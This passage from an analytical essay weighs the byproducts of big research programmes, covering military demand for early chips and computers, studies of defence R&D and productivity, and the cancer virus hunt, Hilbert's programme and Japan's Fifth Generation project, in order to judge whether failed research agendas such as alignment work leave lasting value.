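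The government did support the wider semiconductor industry. Ginzberg, Kuhn and colleagues, in *Economic Impact of Large Public Programs* (1976), put direct government spending on semiconductor research and production methods at $66 million between 1955 and 1961. In 1956 the Defense Department set aside $14 million to improve transistor manufacturing. Twelve companies won contracts for 30 types of transistor and had to deliver about 3,000 of each type from a production line that could make that many in a month. The department paid for about a quarter of the industry's research in 1958 and 1959, including money that reached semiconductor companies through weapons contractors.

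Noyce thought government research money had mattered mostly by encouraging companies to spend their own. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he estimated that an initial $2 million from the government had led to about $100 million of research and development. His company, Fairchild, sold chips for military use, so he had reason to speak well of his customers, and companies would surely have spent some of that money anyway.

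### What Minuteman and Apollo added

In the early 1960s, civilian manufacturers had little reason to use chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, chips were relatively slow, replaced only a handful of components each, and cost many times as much as separate transistors that did the same job. Missile designers cared more about size and power. In 1961, Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer for the Air Force in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 separate components.

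Two programmes then began to buy chips in quantity. NASA used them in the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft. In autumn 1962, Texas Instruments won a contract to develop 13 custom circuits for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. By 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of chips.

The table gives Ginzberg and colleagues' figures for American chip sales and prices. The early figures are partly estimates, and the defence and space share includes a few other agencies, such as the CIA.

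| Year | Total sales | Defence and space share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.00 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

Between 1962 and 1965, defence and space buyers spent about $111 million on chips, or four fifths of all sales. These orders helped lower prices because manufacturers got better at making chips as they made more of them. Semiconductor companies estimated that the cost of a new component fell by 20% to 30% each time the total number they had ever made doubled.

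The sales figures fit this estimate. Dividing each year's sales by the average price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Between the end of 1962 and the end of 1968, the running total of chips sold doubled between 11 and 12 times while the price fell by 95%, or about 23% per doubling.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of what military and space orders contributed. By the end of 1965 the industry had sold about 12 million chips, about 3 million of them to other customers. Without the military and space orders, the running total would have been two doublings behind, and the price about 70% higher. The gap could have been larger, since civilian customers would have bought fewer chips at the higher price. But the calculation assumes that the growth in production caused the whole fall in price, and engineers would have found some of the improvements anyway.

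Ginzberg and colleagues explain that companies had to experiment with their methods, not just practice them, to cut costs. For example, a company might change the temperature at which it prepared crystals or find better ways to control contamination. Strict military and NASA standards gave companies a reason to experiment. Twenty-two component makers took part in the procurement for the Apollo computer. Several worked with the computer's designers for seven or eight years without selling NASA any components, because they learned so much from trying to meet the specifications.

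Civilian buyers may even have got chips that the military had rejected. When Fairchild cut its prices in May 1964, the trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported that spokesmen for two competitors accused it of dumping chips that could not meet government specifications. If they were right, military orders had paid for production lines whose substandard chips were still good enough for civilian use. But the competitors had an obvious motive to make this accusation.

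The military also bought from companies with no track record in the business. In 1957, newcomers to electronic components supplied 69% of the government's semiconductors, slightly more than their 64% share of the whole market. The newcomers also benefited from AT&T's willingness to license its transistor patents, which a government antitrust suit probably encouraged.

Japan built a large semiconductor industry mainly on radios, televisions and calculators, so military demand was not the only way to start one. But Japanese companies began with American inventions, and nobody knows how quickly chip prices would have fallen if manufacturers everywhere had depended on civilian orders.

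The chip is therefore an awkward precedent for byproducts of alignment research. Private companies invented it on purpose, and the government's largest contribution was to buy it early. A research programme that places no large orders can't be expected to have the same effect.

### Computers

The US government did more to create the computer. The Army financed ENIAC, an electronic computer designed mainly to calculate the paths of shells and bombs, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1946. In the 1950s, government contracts paid for about 60% of IBM's research and development. Defence and space agencies were the main customers for computer hardware until 1962.

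The clearest case of transfer began with SAGE, the Air Force's air defence system, which opened its first centre in 1958. Its computers took in radar signals and tracked approaching aircraft in real time, whereas most computers of the time processed jobs in batches. American Airlines needed a similarly quick response to sell seats from many offices at once. In 1964 it introduced SABRE, a $30 million reservation system. Ginzberg and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could have built SABRE so early without the experience of SAGE.

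Britain had some of the first computers too, but its military agencies doubted their value. The main public fund for computer development spent only $2.5 million between 1947 and 1957, and the number of British computer manufacturers fell from ten to three by the mid-1960s. This suggests that military money helped the American computer industry, although American companies also had a much larger home market, and IBM developed its most successful commercial machines of the 1960s with its own money.

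Ginzberg's team at Columbia University worked closely with NASA on the study and met its deputy administrator about every three months. They also relied on interviews with executives whose companies had government contracts. Their sales and price figures come from official and industry statistics, but their views on what would have happened without the government are less reliable.

### Why transfer was rarely automatic

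In *Beyond Spinoff* (1992), John Alic, Lewis Branscomb and three colleagues argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson from such successes, because military technology seldom reached civilian markets by itself. Secrecy kept companies from learning about it, and much of it was designed to meet requirements that civilians didn't have. Household products have to be cheap, but a missile part may have to survive violent acceleration and years in storage.

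The microwave oven was a byproduct of military work, and it shows how much commercial development a civilian use can need even after someone notices it. Percy Spencer, an engineer at the military contractor Raytheon, realised in 1945 that the tubes that generate radar waves could also cook food. Raytheon introduced its first oven in 1947, but it was about as tall as a person and cost thousands of dollars. Raytheon's subsidiary Amana did not bring out a popular countertop model until 1967.

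By the 1980s, technology was often moving from civilian industry to the military. Chip makers served mostly civilian customers and brought out new products every few years. A weapon could take more than a decade to develop, so its electronics might be out of date before it entered service. In 1980 the Defense Department started a programme to help military chips catch up with commercial ones.

The economists Robin Cowan and Dominique Foray suggested in 1995 that military research has the largest spillovers early in a technology's life. Nobody yet knows which designs will work, so one group's experiments inform everyone, and armed forces can afford to try several approaches. Later, engineers refine the technology for particular users, whose needs differ. In 1962 missile builders and calculator makers could both benefit from better ways of making a chip. Once the basic methods were reliable,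 missile builders wanted chips that resisted radiation, while calculator makers wanted cheaper ones. If Cowan and Foray are right, the chip and the early computer are poor guides to the likely civilian benefits of later military research.

Britain deliberately tried to move military inventions into civilian use. In the mid-1980s, private investors set up Defence Technology Enterprises to search the Ministry of Defence's laboratories for inventions and license them to civilian companies. The business lasted only a few years. Such a company has to pay for its search immediately, but earns royalties only after a customer has turned a laboratory result into a product and sold it. The laboratories may therefore have had useful inventions, but the company's closure counts against the idea that valuable ones were ready to sell.

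The way a military agency asks for research may also affect how widely people can use the results. The US Air Force has traditionally specified a narrow technology and invited small companies to compete for an award to develop it. In 2018 it also began running open calls, in which companies propose anything they think the Air Force could use. Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied both approaches in *Opening up Military Innovation*, first released in 2021, by comparing companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly missed one. The two groups should otherwise be similar.

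Winning an open award made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to win other military contracts later. Winning a conventional award had neither effect, although it helped companies win more awards from the same programme. Venture capitalists usually want a large civilian market, so their interest suggests wider use but doesn't show that a civilian product resulted. The open calls also attracted different companies, which may explain part of the contrast.

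This seems to conflict with the finding that NIH's targeted calls had slightly more spillover than its other grants. But a targeted NIH call names an area of science and lets researchers choose their experiments, while a conventional Air Force call can almost describe the device to be built. Work towards a broad goal leaves more room for other uses than work to a detailed specification.

### Effects on private research

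Military research could also help the civilian economy without any identifiable spinoff, if it led companies to do more research. It could also reduce companies' research by drawing away scientists they would otherwise have hired. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested for both effects with data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French companies.

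Like NASA's contracts, defence research money may go to industries that are already growing. The economists therefore used changes in the overall defence research budget to predict how much each industry would receive. If a country spends more on defence research, its aerospace industry will probably receive a large share of the increase, mostly regardless of how well aerospace companies are doing.

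Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research by 5% to 6%. In an industry where the government spends $100 million on research and companies spend $200 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend an extra $10 million to $12 million. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, and the additional private research raised productivity.

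Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that military research funding in World War II had effects that lasted for decades. They studied the wartime research office that Vannevar Bush ran, which signed over 2,200 contracts with companies and universities. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, puts the contracts' value at roughly $7.4 billion in today's money. Gross and Sampat identified the inventions that came from these contracts and examined what happened afterwards in the places and technical fields that received the money.

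Those places became centres of invention, with more high-technology start-ups and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think the growth sustained itself, because researchers and companies benefit from being close to others in the same field. The office favoured strong laboratories, some of which would have grown without it. The war also came at a promising time for spinoffs by Cowan and Foray's reasoning, because radar and much of electronics were still new.

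### Effects on national productivity

Evidence for the American economy as a whole is less favourable to military research. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined changes in the research budgets of five large federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. In the December 2025 version, they estimate how these changes affected business productivity, meaning the part of output not explained by the amount of labour and capital.

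Congress may change research spending because of the state of the economy, which also affects productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find the reasons for 257 significant changes. They set aside 46 that responded to recessions, inflation or other short-term economic problems. The rest were made for reasons such as keeping up with Soviet missiles or reducing deaths from cancer. They then estimated how productivity changed over the following 15 years.

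After an increase in non-defence research, productivity changed little for several years and then rose gradually. An increase that added 1% to the government's total stock of research raised productivity by about 0.2% after 15 years. Some of this gain was indirect, because state and local governments also built more infrastructure.

After removing the contribution of infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that non-defence research had a return of 140% to 210%, so an extra dollar of research adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year. A rough calculation gives a figure in this range. They estimated that a 1% increase in the stock of non-defence research raises output by about 0.06%. That stock has averaged 3.9% of GDP, so a 1% increase costs 0.039% of GDP, and dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives a return of about 150%.

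NASA accounted for the largest part of the extra non-defence spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated a similar rise in productivity whether they used only NASA's budget or left it out, although leaving it out made the estimate much less certain. This is better evidence for the value of space research than the return ratios of the 1970s, but it still depends heavily on the rise and fall of NASA's budget around the Moon landing, which also made those ratios hard to trust.

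Defence research had no clear lasting effect on productivity. Productivity was higher between about two and eight years after an increase in defence research, but the gain then disappeared. The later estimates were negative, though generally too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Non-defence research had a stronger but slower relationship with productivity. Clancy observes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that this contrast also appears in the simple correlations, so the statistical adjustments do not create it.

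Secrecy is one likely reason for the difference. The type of work is another, since up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, which turns existing knowledge into particular products. More of each extra non-defence dollar went to basic research, up to 32 cents, and that support lasted longer.

De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, found a similar contrast in 69 other countries between 1980 and 2019. A US budget increase equal to 1% of the existing stock of non-defence research raised foreign productivity by up to 0.6%, and the equivalent increase for defence research raised it by up to 0.4%. The effect of non-defence research lasted much longer. The two studies share authors and a list of budget changes, so the newer one is only partly independent support.

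Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico, whose work Fieldhouse and Mertens cite, reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025. They found that increases in American military spending raised output and productivity in the long run, and attributed these gains to the larger share of government spending that went to research. Economists therefore still disagree about whether military research raises long-run productivity.

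### How these findings can all be true

Timing explains part of the apparent conflict. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that each extra dollar of defence research at first raised the stock of private research, by up to 85 cents after about five years, but that the stock later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. A study of the early years would find that defence money draws in private money, as Moretti and colleagues did, even if the increase was temporary.

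One place can also gain at the expense of another. Suppose military contracts let electronics companies in one city hire 100 engineers, 70 of whom leave similar jobs elsewhere in the country. The city gains 100 engineers, but the country gains at most 30. The same can happen between industries if aerospace companies recruit from car makers. Wartime contracts could therefore have created the centres of invention that Gross and Sampat describe, even if the country as a whole gained less than those centres did.

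Private research and patents may also have little civilian use. A company may spend its own money on a better missile engine to win the next contract. This counts as private research and may lead to a patent, but it doesn't help a supermarket or a car factory produce more.

A worthwhile gain could also be too small to detect in national statistics. The government's total stock of research has averaged about 6.6% of GDP, so a 1% increase is 0.066% of GDP. If defence research had an annual return of 50%, that increase would raise output by only 0.033%. A 50% return would be excellent, but the effect on output would be about a sixth of what Fieldhouse and Mertens found for non-defence research, and their estimates for defence are much less precise.

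Fifteen years may also be too short to show the full effect of research. The first chips were sold in 1962, and fifteen years later few offices had a computer on every desk and much of the chip's effect on productivity was still to come. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured changes in research budgets, but the armed forces buy finished missiles from separate procurement budgets, so a study of research budgets would miss part of how military customers helped the chip develop.

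## What survives when a research programme misses its main goal?

NASA reached the Moon and the Air Force got its missiles, so their byproducts added to a result the government already wanted. A defender of a failed agenda needs precedents from programmes that missed their main goal. Three well-known ones are the American search for a human cancer virus, the German mathematician David Hilbert's plan to prove that mathematics contains no contradictions, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. They left very different amounts behind. For each, we can ask what remained, how soon people recognised its value, whether it depended on the original goal, and whether it would have appeared anyway.

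### The hunt for a human cancer virus

Around 1910 the American pathologist Peyton Rous ground up a tumour from a hen, filtered out everything as large as a bacterium, and used what was left to give other chickens tumours. He had found a virus that causes cancer, but most researchers doubted that it mattered for people, who do not catch cancer from one another. Other scientists also failed to replicate some of the early work (Lipsick 2021, *A History of Cancer Research*). Interest revived in the 1950s, when Ludwik Gross showed that a virus could cause leukaemia in mice.

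The polio vaccine also helped. Robin Scheffler, a historian at MIT and the author of *A Contagious Cause* (2019), told the Cancer History Project that the vaccine had arrived much sooner than most experts had predicted. Its early arrival encouraged officials to think that they could achieve an ambitious medical goal with enough money, and it left many polio virologists needing a new problem to work on.

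The US National Cancer Institute obtained a special appropriation of $10 million and in 1964 started what became the Special Virus Cancer Program. Carl Baker, who later directed the institute, recalled in an interview excerpted in The Cancer Letter that he and two colleagues had drawn up the plan in three weeks. They wanted to find a virus that caused cancer in people and develop a vaccine against it. Using management methods borrowed from NASA and the Defense Department, the institute prepared for every stage at once, including mass production of the vaccine, before researchers agreed that such a virus existed. Scheffler searched medical journals, annual reports and congressional testimony for a discovery that had justified the spending, but could not find one.

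According to MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery* (2019), the institute spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over 15 years, more than the Human Genome Project cost. It never found a single virus behind human cancer. The original idea was partly right, since MIT News reports that viruses cause about one in six human cancers. But several different viruses are responsible, and some of the important work on them happened elsewhere. Researchers in London, for example, first saw the Epstein-Barr virus in tumour samples flown in from Africa.

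Scientists complained about the programme long before it ended. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974) describes the findings of a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder, which spent a year reviewing the programme. In the 1972 fiscal year the programme had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, or about $320,000 each, while the institute's ordinary virology grants averaged about $70,000. Contract reviewers usually held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 they often sat on the committee that reviewed their own. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, and Zinder's committee blamed this for some of the poor research. It concluded that the programme seemed to have become "an end in itself".

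The committee did not object to the science. It thought viruses probably caused some human cancers and considered the institute's spending on virology appropriate. It also wanted the programme to keep supplying standardised viruses, cells and chemical reagents, and to offer them to outside scientists, who had sometimes been unable to get them.

By 1976 the hope of a vaccine was fading. In The Cancer Letter's *Move Starts to Strip Anticancer Drug Regulation From FDA* (1976), the programme's head, John Moloney, says its goals have changed and it no longer aims only to find a virus particle and make a vaccine from it. The institute disbanded the programme in 1978.

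### Retroviruses, cancer genes and AIDS

Much of the programme's lasting value came from research on a group of viruses, including Rous's, that store their genes as RNA rather than DNA. Howard Temin, at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed that these viruses copy their genes into DNA and insert the copy into the infected cell's chromosomes, but nobody had found an enzyme that could make it. In 1970 Temin and Satoshi Mizutani found one, as did David Baltimore, working separately. The enzyme is called reverse transcriptase, and the viruses are now called retroviruses.

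Moloney counted Baltimore's discovery among the programme's achievements because the programme had supplied Baltimore with materials. Robert Gallo, an NCI virologist, made the same claim to his former director, Baker, in *Interview of Dr. Robert Gallo* (1995), but added that it might not apply to Temin. If Temin did not need the programme's help, scientists would have known about the enzyme in 1970 without the programme. The programme probably mattered more afterwards, when many laboratories wanted the enzyme as a tool. Gallo recalled using large quantities of a chicken virus that a supplier named Joe Beard produced for this work.

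The most important result was a new explanation of cancer. *How Tumor Virology Evolved into Cancer Biology and Transformed Oncology* (Varmus, 2017) describes how Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, found it. They wanted to know where Rous's virus had got *src*, the gene that makes cells cancerous. Another virologist, Peter Vogt, had isolated mutants of the virus that had lost the gene but could still multiply. The San Francisco group made radioactive DNA copies of the full virus's genes and removed every piece that matched the mutant, which left only pieces from *src*. In 1976 they reported that these pieces also matched DNA from healthy, uninfected chickens and from other birds.

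The virus had therefore picked up the gene from a normal animal cell. Researchers soon traced other viral cancer genes, or oncogenes, to normal cells in the same way. By the mid-1980s they had found damaged versions of these genes in human tumours that no virus had caused. The leukaemia drug Gleevec blocks the protein made by a gene that virologists knew from a mouse leukaemia virus.

This result contradicted a theory popular within the programme. Robert Huebner, one of its leading scientists, and George Todaro had proposed in 1969 that oncogenes belonged to viruses that animals inherit in a dormant form. Varmus and his colleagues showed that the genes belonged to the cell itself. Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* that the programme's planning and infrastructure directly helped overturn its assumption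 that viruses caused cancer.

How much credit the programme deserves is still disputed. MIT News calls the discovery of oncogenes a direct result of its funding. But the decisive experiment took place in a university laboratory, with mutants from another laboratory, to answer a question that the group had chosen. The field also had other funding. In 1972 NIH spent about $58 million on ordinary grants for cancer-related virology, compared with the programme's $42 million in contracts. Charities paid for some of the work too. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that the biochemist Paul Berg applied to the American Cancer Society in 1970 for money to splice genes using a tumour virus. Without the programme, the field would still have existed, but it would have been smaller and worse equipped.

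Varmus considers whether scientists would have found *src* anyway once they began to sequence whole genomes, perhaps 25 years later. The delay for oncogenes in general would probably have been shorter. In 1982, only six years after the *src* result, several groups identified a damaged human gene by testing directly for its ability to make cells cancerous, a method that does not require a virus. But those groups could interpret their gene quickly because virologists already had a viral version with the same mutations. The programme and the rest of tumour virology may therefore have saved between a few years and two decades.

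The link to AIDS is less direct. In 1980 Gallo's group published the first known human retrovirus, HTLV-1, which causes a rare leukaemia. Gallo estimated that 80% to 90% of the reagents in the first few papers came from the programme. The group needed them to prove that the virus was not an animal virus contaminating the samples. It also needed to grow human T cells, a type of white blood cell, and could do so because it had accidentally discovered a growth factor. Gallo did not credit that discovery to the programme.

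Doctors first noticed AIDS a year later. In the Cancer Research Institute's *When AIDS Was a Cancer*, the virologist Anders Vahlne doubts that anyone would have looked for a retrovirus as its cause if HTLV-1 had been unknown. A French team at the Pasteur Institute was the first to isolate the virus now called HIV, and *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses* reports that Gallo recognised this. So the programme helped to discover HTLV-1, which suggested where to look for HIV, but another team found HIV. The programme's contribution could still be worth a great deal, because even a few months' delay in identifying HIV would have meant more infections from donated blood.

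Many of the strongest claims for the programme come from people who ran it or benefited from it. Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, says it provided the basis for discovering AIDS and laid the groundwork for molecular biology. Abir-Am (2020) is more sceptical in *Robin W. Scheffler, A Contagious Cause*, a review of Scheffler's book. She finds the book's claims about AIDS and the Human Genome Project "alluded to rather than developed", and points out that the money might have done more good in clinical research or the study of environmental causes.

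The programme's field also produced misleading results. During the 1970s a leading New York laboratory reported signs of retroviruses in many human cancers. Other scientists could not confirm the reports, and *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research*, which Gallo co-wrote, says the reaction against them increased the prejudice against human retroviruses. The first journal to receive a major paper on HTLV-1 rejected it immediately, commenting in effect that everyone knew there were no human retroviruses.

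### Recognition came after the programme ended

Officials had to judge the programme before most of this was clear. Gallo thought it ironic that the institute was closing the programme just as its successes became visible. In 1982 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, urged the institute to correct what he called an unfair public belief that the programme had failed. Bishop and Varmus won the Nobel Prize in 1989, 11 years after the programme ended.

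The original goal also affected what people counted as success. Scheffler describes a 1978 meeting at which Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, argued for a vaccine because the virus seemed to cause liver cancer. Baltimore replied that scientists did not understand how it did so. He added, in Scheffler's paraphrase, that preventing every case of liver cancer in Africa would not meet the institute's duty to deal with cancer in the United States. The hepatitis B vaccine became one of the most effective measures against cancer anywhere and was very close to what the programme had originally promised, but the experts at that meeting were looking for something else.

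The search also had no obvious end. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir about a retrovirus researcher, describes a team that Huebner supported to survey cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, a common group of viruses. The survey found nothing, but its question was narrow enough for that result to be useful, and the team moved on to retroviruses. No number of negative surveys, however, could prove that human cancer viruses did not exist. Gallo kept looking partly because a virus that causes leukaemia in cattle leaves almost no trace in the sick animal, so a human one might be equally hard to detect.

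### Hilbert's programme

Hilbert's goal was precise enough for someone to prove it unreachable. Around 1900, mathematicians found contradictions in the new theory of sets. The simplest was Bertrand Russell's, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. This matters because in ordinary logic a single contradiction allows a proof of any statement. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer wanted to give up some of the usual ways of reasoning about infinite collections, but Hilbert wanted to keep them and prove that they could not lead to a contradiction.

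In the early 1920s Hilbert set out a two-step plan. Mathematicians would first write their subject as a formal system, with a fixed list of symbols, axioms and rules, so that anyone could check a proof mechanically. They would then prove that the system was consistent, meaning that no sequence of permitted steps could lead to a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This second proof had to be finitary, using only simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which even his critic Brouwer accepted. A proof that relied on infinite sets would have assumed the methods in dispute.

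Hilbert also expected the axioms to be enough to settle every mathematical question. In *Principles of Mathematical Logic* (1928), he and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, which is to find a procedure that determines, in a finite number of steps, whether any given formula of basic logic is valid.

Kurt Gödel, a 24-year-old logician in Vienna, showed in 1931 that the main plan could not work. He gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. A formal system that includes arithmetic can therefore express facts about its own proofs. Gödel used this to construct a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. A proof of G would make G false, and the system could then also prove the opposite of G. So if the system is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true. Under a slightly stronger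 assumption, it cannot disprove G either. This result, the first incompleteness theorem, means that no consistent set of axioms of this kind settles every question about whole numbers.

The second theorem comes from carrying out the same argument inside the system. The system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency. Finitary reasoning seems to be much weaker than full arithmetic, so it cannot prove the consistency of arithmetic either.

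Gödel could prove this only because Hilbert had said exactly what counted as a formal system and what a consistency proof had to show. A goal such as "put mathematics on a firmer footing" would have been too vague to refute. Hilbert left only "finitary" without an exact definition, so people could still argue about that part of the plan. Gödel at first left open whether some finitary argument might lie outside the formal systems he had studied.

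The decision problem had a similar outcome. Solving it would have taken only one procedure that worked, but proving it unsolvable meant ruling out every possible procedure, which required defining what a procedure is. Alonzo Church in Princeton and Alan Turing in Cambridge did this independently in 1936. Turing imagined a machine that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. He argued that such a machine could carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules. He also showed that a single "universal" machine could imitate any other machine whose description was on its tape.

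A later, simplified version of Turing's proof starts from the assumption that a machine H can always determine whether a given machine will eventually stop. Someone could then use H to build a machine D that reads the description of any machine and determines whether that machine would stop when given its own description. If it would, D runs for ever, and if it would not, D stops. When given its own description, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. He also showed how to translate questions about what a machine will do into formulas of logic. A general procedure for testing formulas would answer those questions too, so it cannot exist either.

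### What Hilbert's programme left behind

Hilbert's programme left a theory of what machines can and cannot compute, and proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen showed that arithmetic is consistent if one allows a single principle stronger than Hilbert's finitary methods. His result gave logicians a way to measure the strength of the assumptions each part of mathematics requires. The programme cost little more than the salaries of a few mathematicians.

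Experts recognised the value of some of this immediately. John von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem in September 1930 and by November had worked out the second himself, though Gödel already had it. Turing's paper attracted less notice, and in early 1937 he told his mother that only two people had written to ask for copies. Computer science did not become an established university subject until the 1960s.

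These results depended on the original goal far more closely than oncogenes depended on the search for a vaccine. Gödel's theorems answered Hilbert's question, though not in the way he wanted, so they are negative results rather than byproducts in the strict sense. Turing's universal machine is closer to a byproduct, because he needed it for a proof and it turned out to describe a general-purpose computer. In the early 1930s Church designed a system of logic as a foundation for mathematics, but two of his students proved that it was inconsistent. He kept the part that dealt with functions, called the lambda calculus, and used it to answer the decision problem. The lambda calculus later influenced many programming languages.

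Other people would probably have reached the same results fairly soon. The American logician Emil Post had found much of the idea behind incompleteness in the early 1920s, while studying Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, but did not publish it. In 1936 he also described a procedure almost identical to Turing's without having seen Turing's work. The question mattered more than any one person, since Church and Turing were both trying to answer the one that Hilbert had helped to pose. Engineers built the first electronic computers to do long calculations and did not need Turing's theorem to build them. Historians disagree about how much his paper influenced later designs.

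### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its plans for a new kind of computer at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and increasingly dense chips. The fifth was supposed to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. In 1982 the ministry opened a research institute, ICOT, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. He staffed it largely with young researchers on loan from Japanese computer companies.

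Fuchi's team based the project on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yuki's parent, the computer can infer that Aiko is Yuki's grandparent. The project aimed for 100 million to 1 billion such inferences per second, thousands of times more than existing machines could perform. To reach that speed, hundreds of processors would work on different parts of a problem at once.

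By 1992 the government had spent more than ¥50 billion, or roughly $400 million. ICOT had built several parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, as well as an operating system and a programming language called KL1. One of its programs, which searched for mathematical proofs and counterexamples, settled some open problems in algebra. But ICOT had not produced a machine that could hold a conversation or translate well. Its hardware had no commercial future because ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that a standard workstation could run logic programs at a competitive speed for far less money.

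Evaluators generally praised the engineering more than its effects. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had co-written a 1983 book warning Americans about the project. He later led an American panel that reviewed Japanese work on knowledge-based systems, which apply stored expert knowledge to practical problems. The panel reported in 1993 that ICOT had done well in parallel hardware and software but had little effect on the systems Japanese companies used. The project also trained many researchers and raised the standing of Japanese computer science abroad.

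In 1992 the ministry offered ICOT's software free to anyone in any country, but few people could use it because most of it ran only on ICOT's own machines. A smaller follow-up project produced a version of the KL1 language for ordinary computers. KL1 and its relatives contributed to research on how to write programs that do many things at once. That contribution is probably ICOT's most durable technical result, though groups in Britain and Israel were developing similar languages at the same time.

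The original goal has since become achievable by another route. Computers now converse and translate using what they have learned from enormous amounts of text, rather than rules written by programmers. They also rely on many processors working in parallel, as Fuchi expected, but their chips descend from graphics hardware for video games, and ICOT contributed little to these machines.

The project may have had its largest effect on other governments. Fear of Japanese competition helped justify new computing programmes in the United States, Britain and the European Community, which together cost far more than ICOT. Those governments were reacting to the project's announcement, since ICOT had not yet produced many results.

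### Comparing the three

| | Special Virus Cancer Program | Hilbert's programme | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | A human cancer virus and a vaccine | A finitary proof that mathematics is consistent | Computers that reason and use ordinary language |
| Cost | Over $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars | A few salaries | Roughly $400 million |
| What remained | Research materials, and help with work on retroviruses and oncogenes | Incompleteness theorems, theory of computation, proof theory | Programming languages, software, trained researchers |
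| How soon people recognised it | Mostly after the programme ended | Within months for Gödel, decades for Turing's wider importance | By the end, but with limited uptake |
| Dependence on the original goal | Moderate: the tools suited the search but had other uses | Very close: the results answered the original questions | Close: most of the software assumed logic programming |
| Would it have appeared anyway? | Probably, with a delay of years | Probably, though someone had to pose the questions | Much of it, since others had similar ideas |

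These three cases were selected, as NASA's success stories were, so they cannot show how often failed programmes leave something valuable. The comparison can only suggest what to look for, and each suggestion has a weakness.

Shared materials helped the virus programme most. A purified virus is equally useful to scientists who think viruses cause cancer and those who don't, so the materials kept their value after the theory changed. According to Baker, researchers before the programme had struggled with mislabelled and contaminated cell cultures, and each laboratory had worked largely on its own. ICOT also built tools, but they were useful mainly to people who already accepted its approach to computing.

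Hilbert's programme had no materials to share, but its questions were precise enough that anyone with the training could work on them, including people who had never met Hilbert or who hoped to prove him wrong. Few fields have goals that can be stated so exactly. In 1964, for example, biologists did not know enough about cancer to say what would prove that no human cancer virus existed.

Trained people can take their skills to a new problem, as polio virologists did when they moved into cancer research and cancer virologists did when AIDS appeared. ICOT also trained people, but its technical legacy was modest, so training is evidently not enough. Chance also helped the virologists, because the AIDS epidemic, caused by a retrovirus, began just as they had learned to study retroviruses in people.

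The clearest difference between ICOT and the other two programmes is how much outsiders used their work. University laboratories used the virus programme's materials, and logicians in several countries took up Hilbert's questions, but few people outside Japan could run ICOT's software until the project was over. Judging programmes by how many people used their results risks circular reasoning, since widely used results are almost by definition valuable. It is fairer to ask whether outsiders could get the tools while the work was still going on. They could not always get the virus programme's materials, which is why the Zinder committee wanted it to advertise them widely and supply them on merit.

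## Can unplanned value be predicted?

The argument from byproducts assumes that a funder can tell in advance which agendas are likely to yield something useful beyond their stated goals. This could mean predicting any of four things, each harder than the last: that a large set of projects will yield at least one byproduct, which project will yield it, what field it will be useful in, or how much it will be worth. In 1942, an official could reasonably have expected American war research to help civilian medicine somehow. Picking out the search for poison gas antidotes as the source would have been harder, and few people would have named cancer as the disease. Nobody could have estimated what chemotherapy would be worth over the next 80 years.

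### A portfolio of 20 projects

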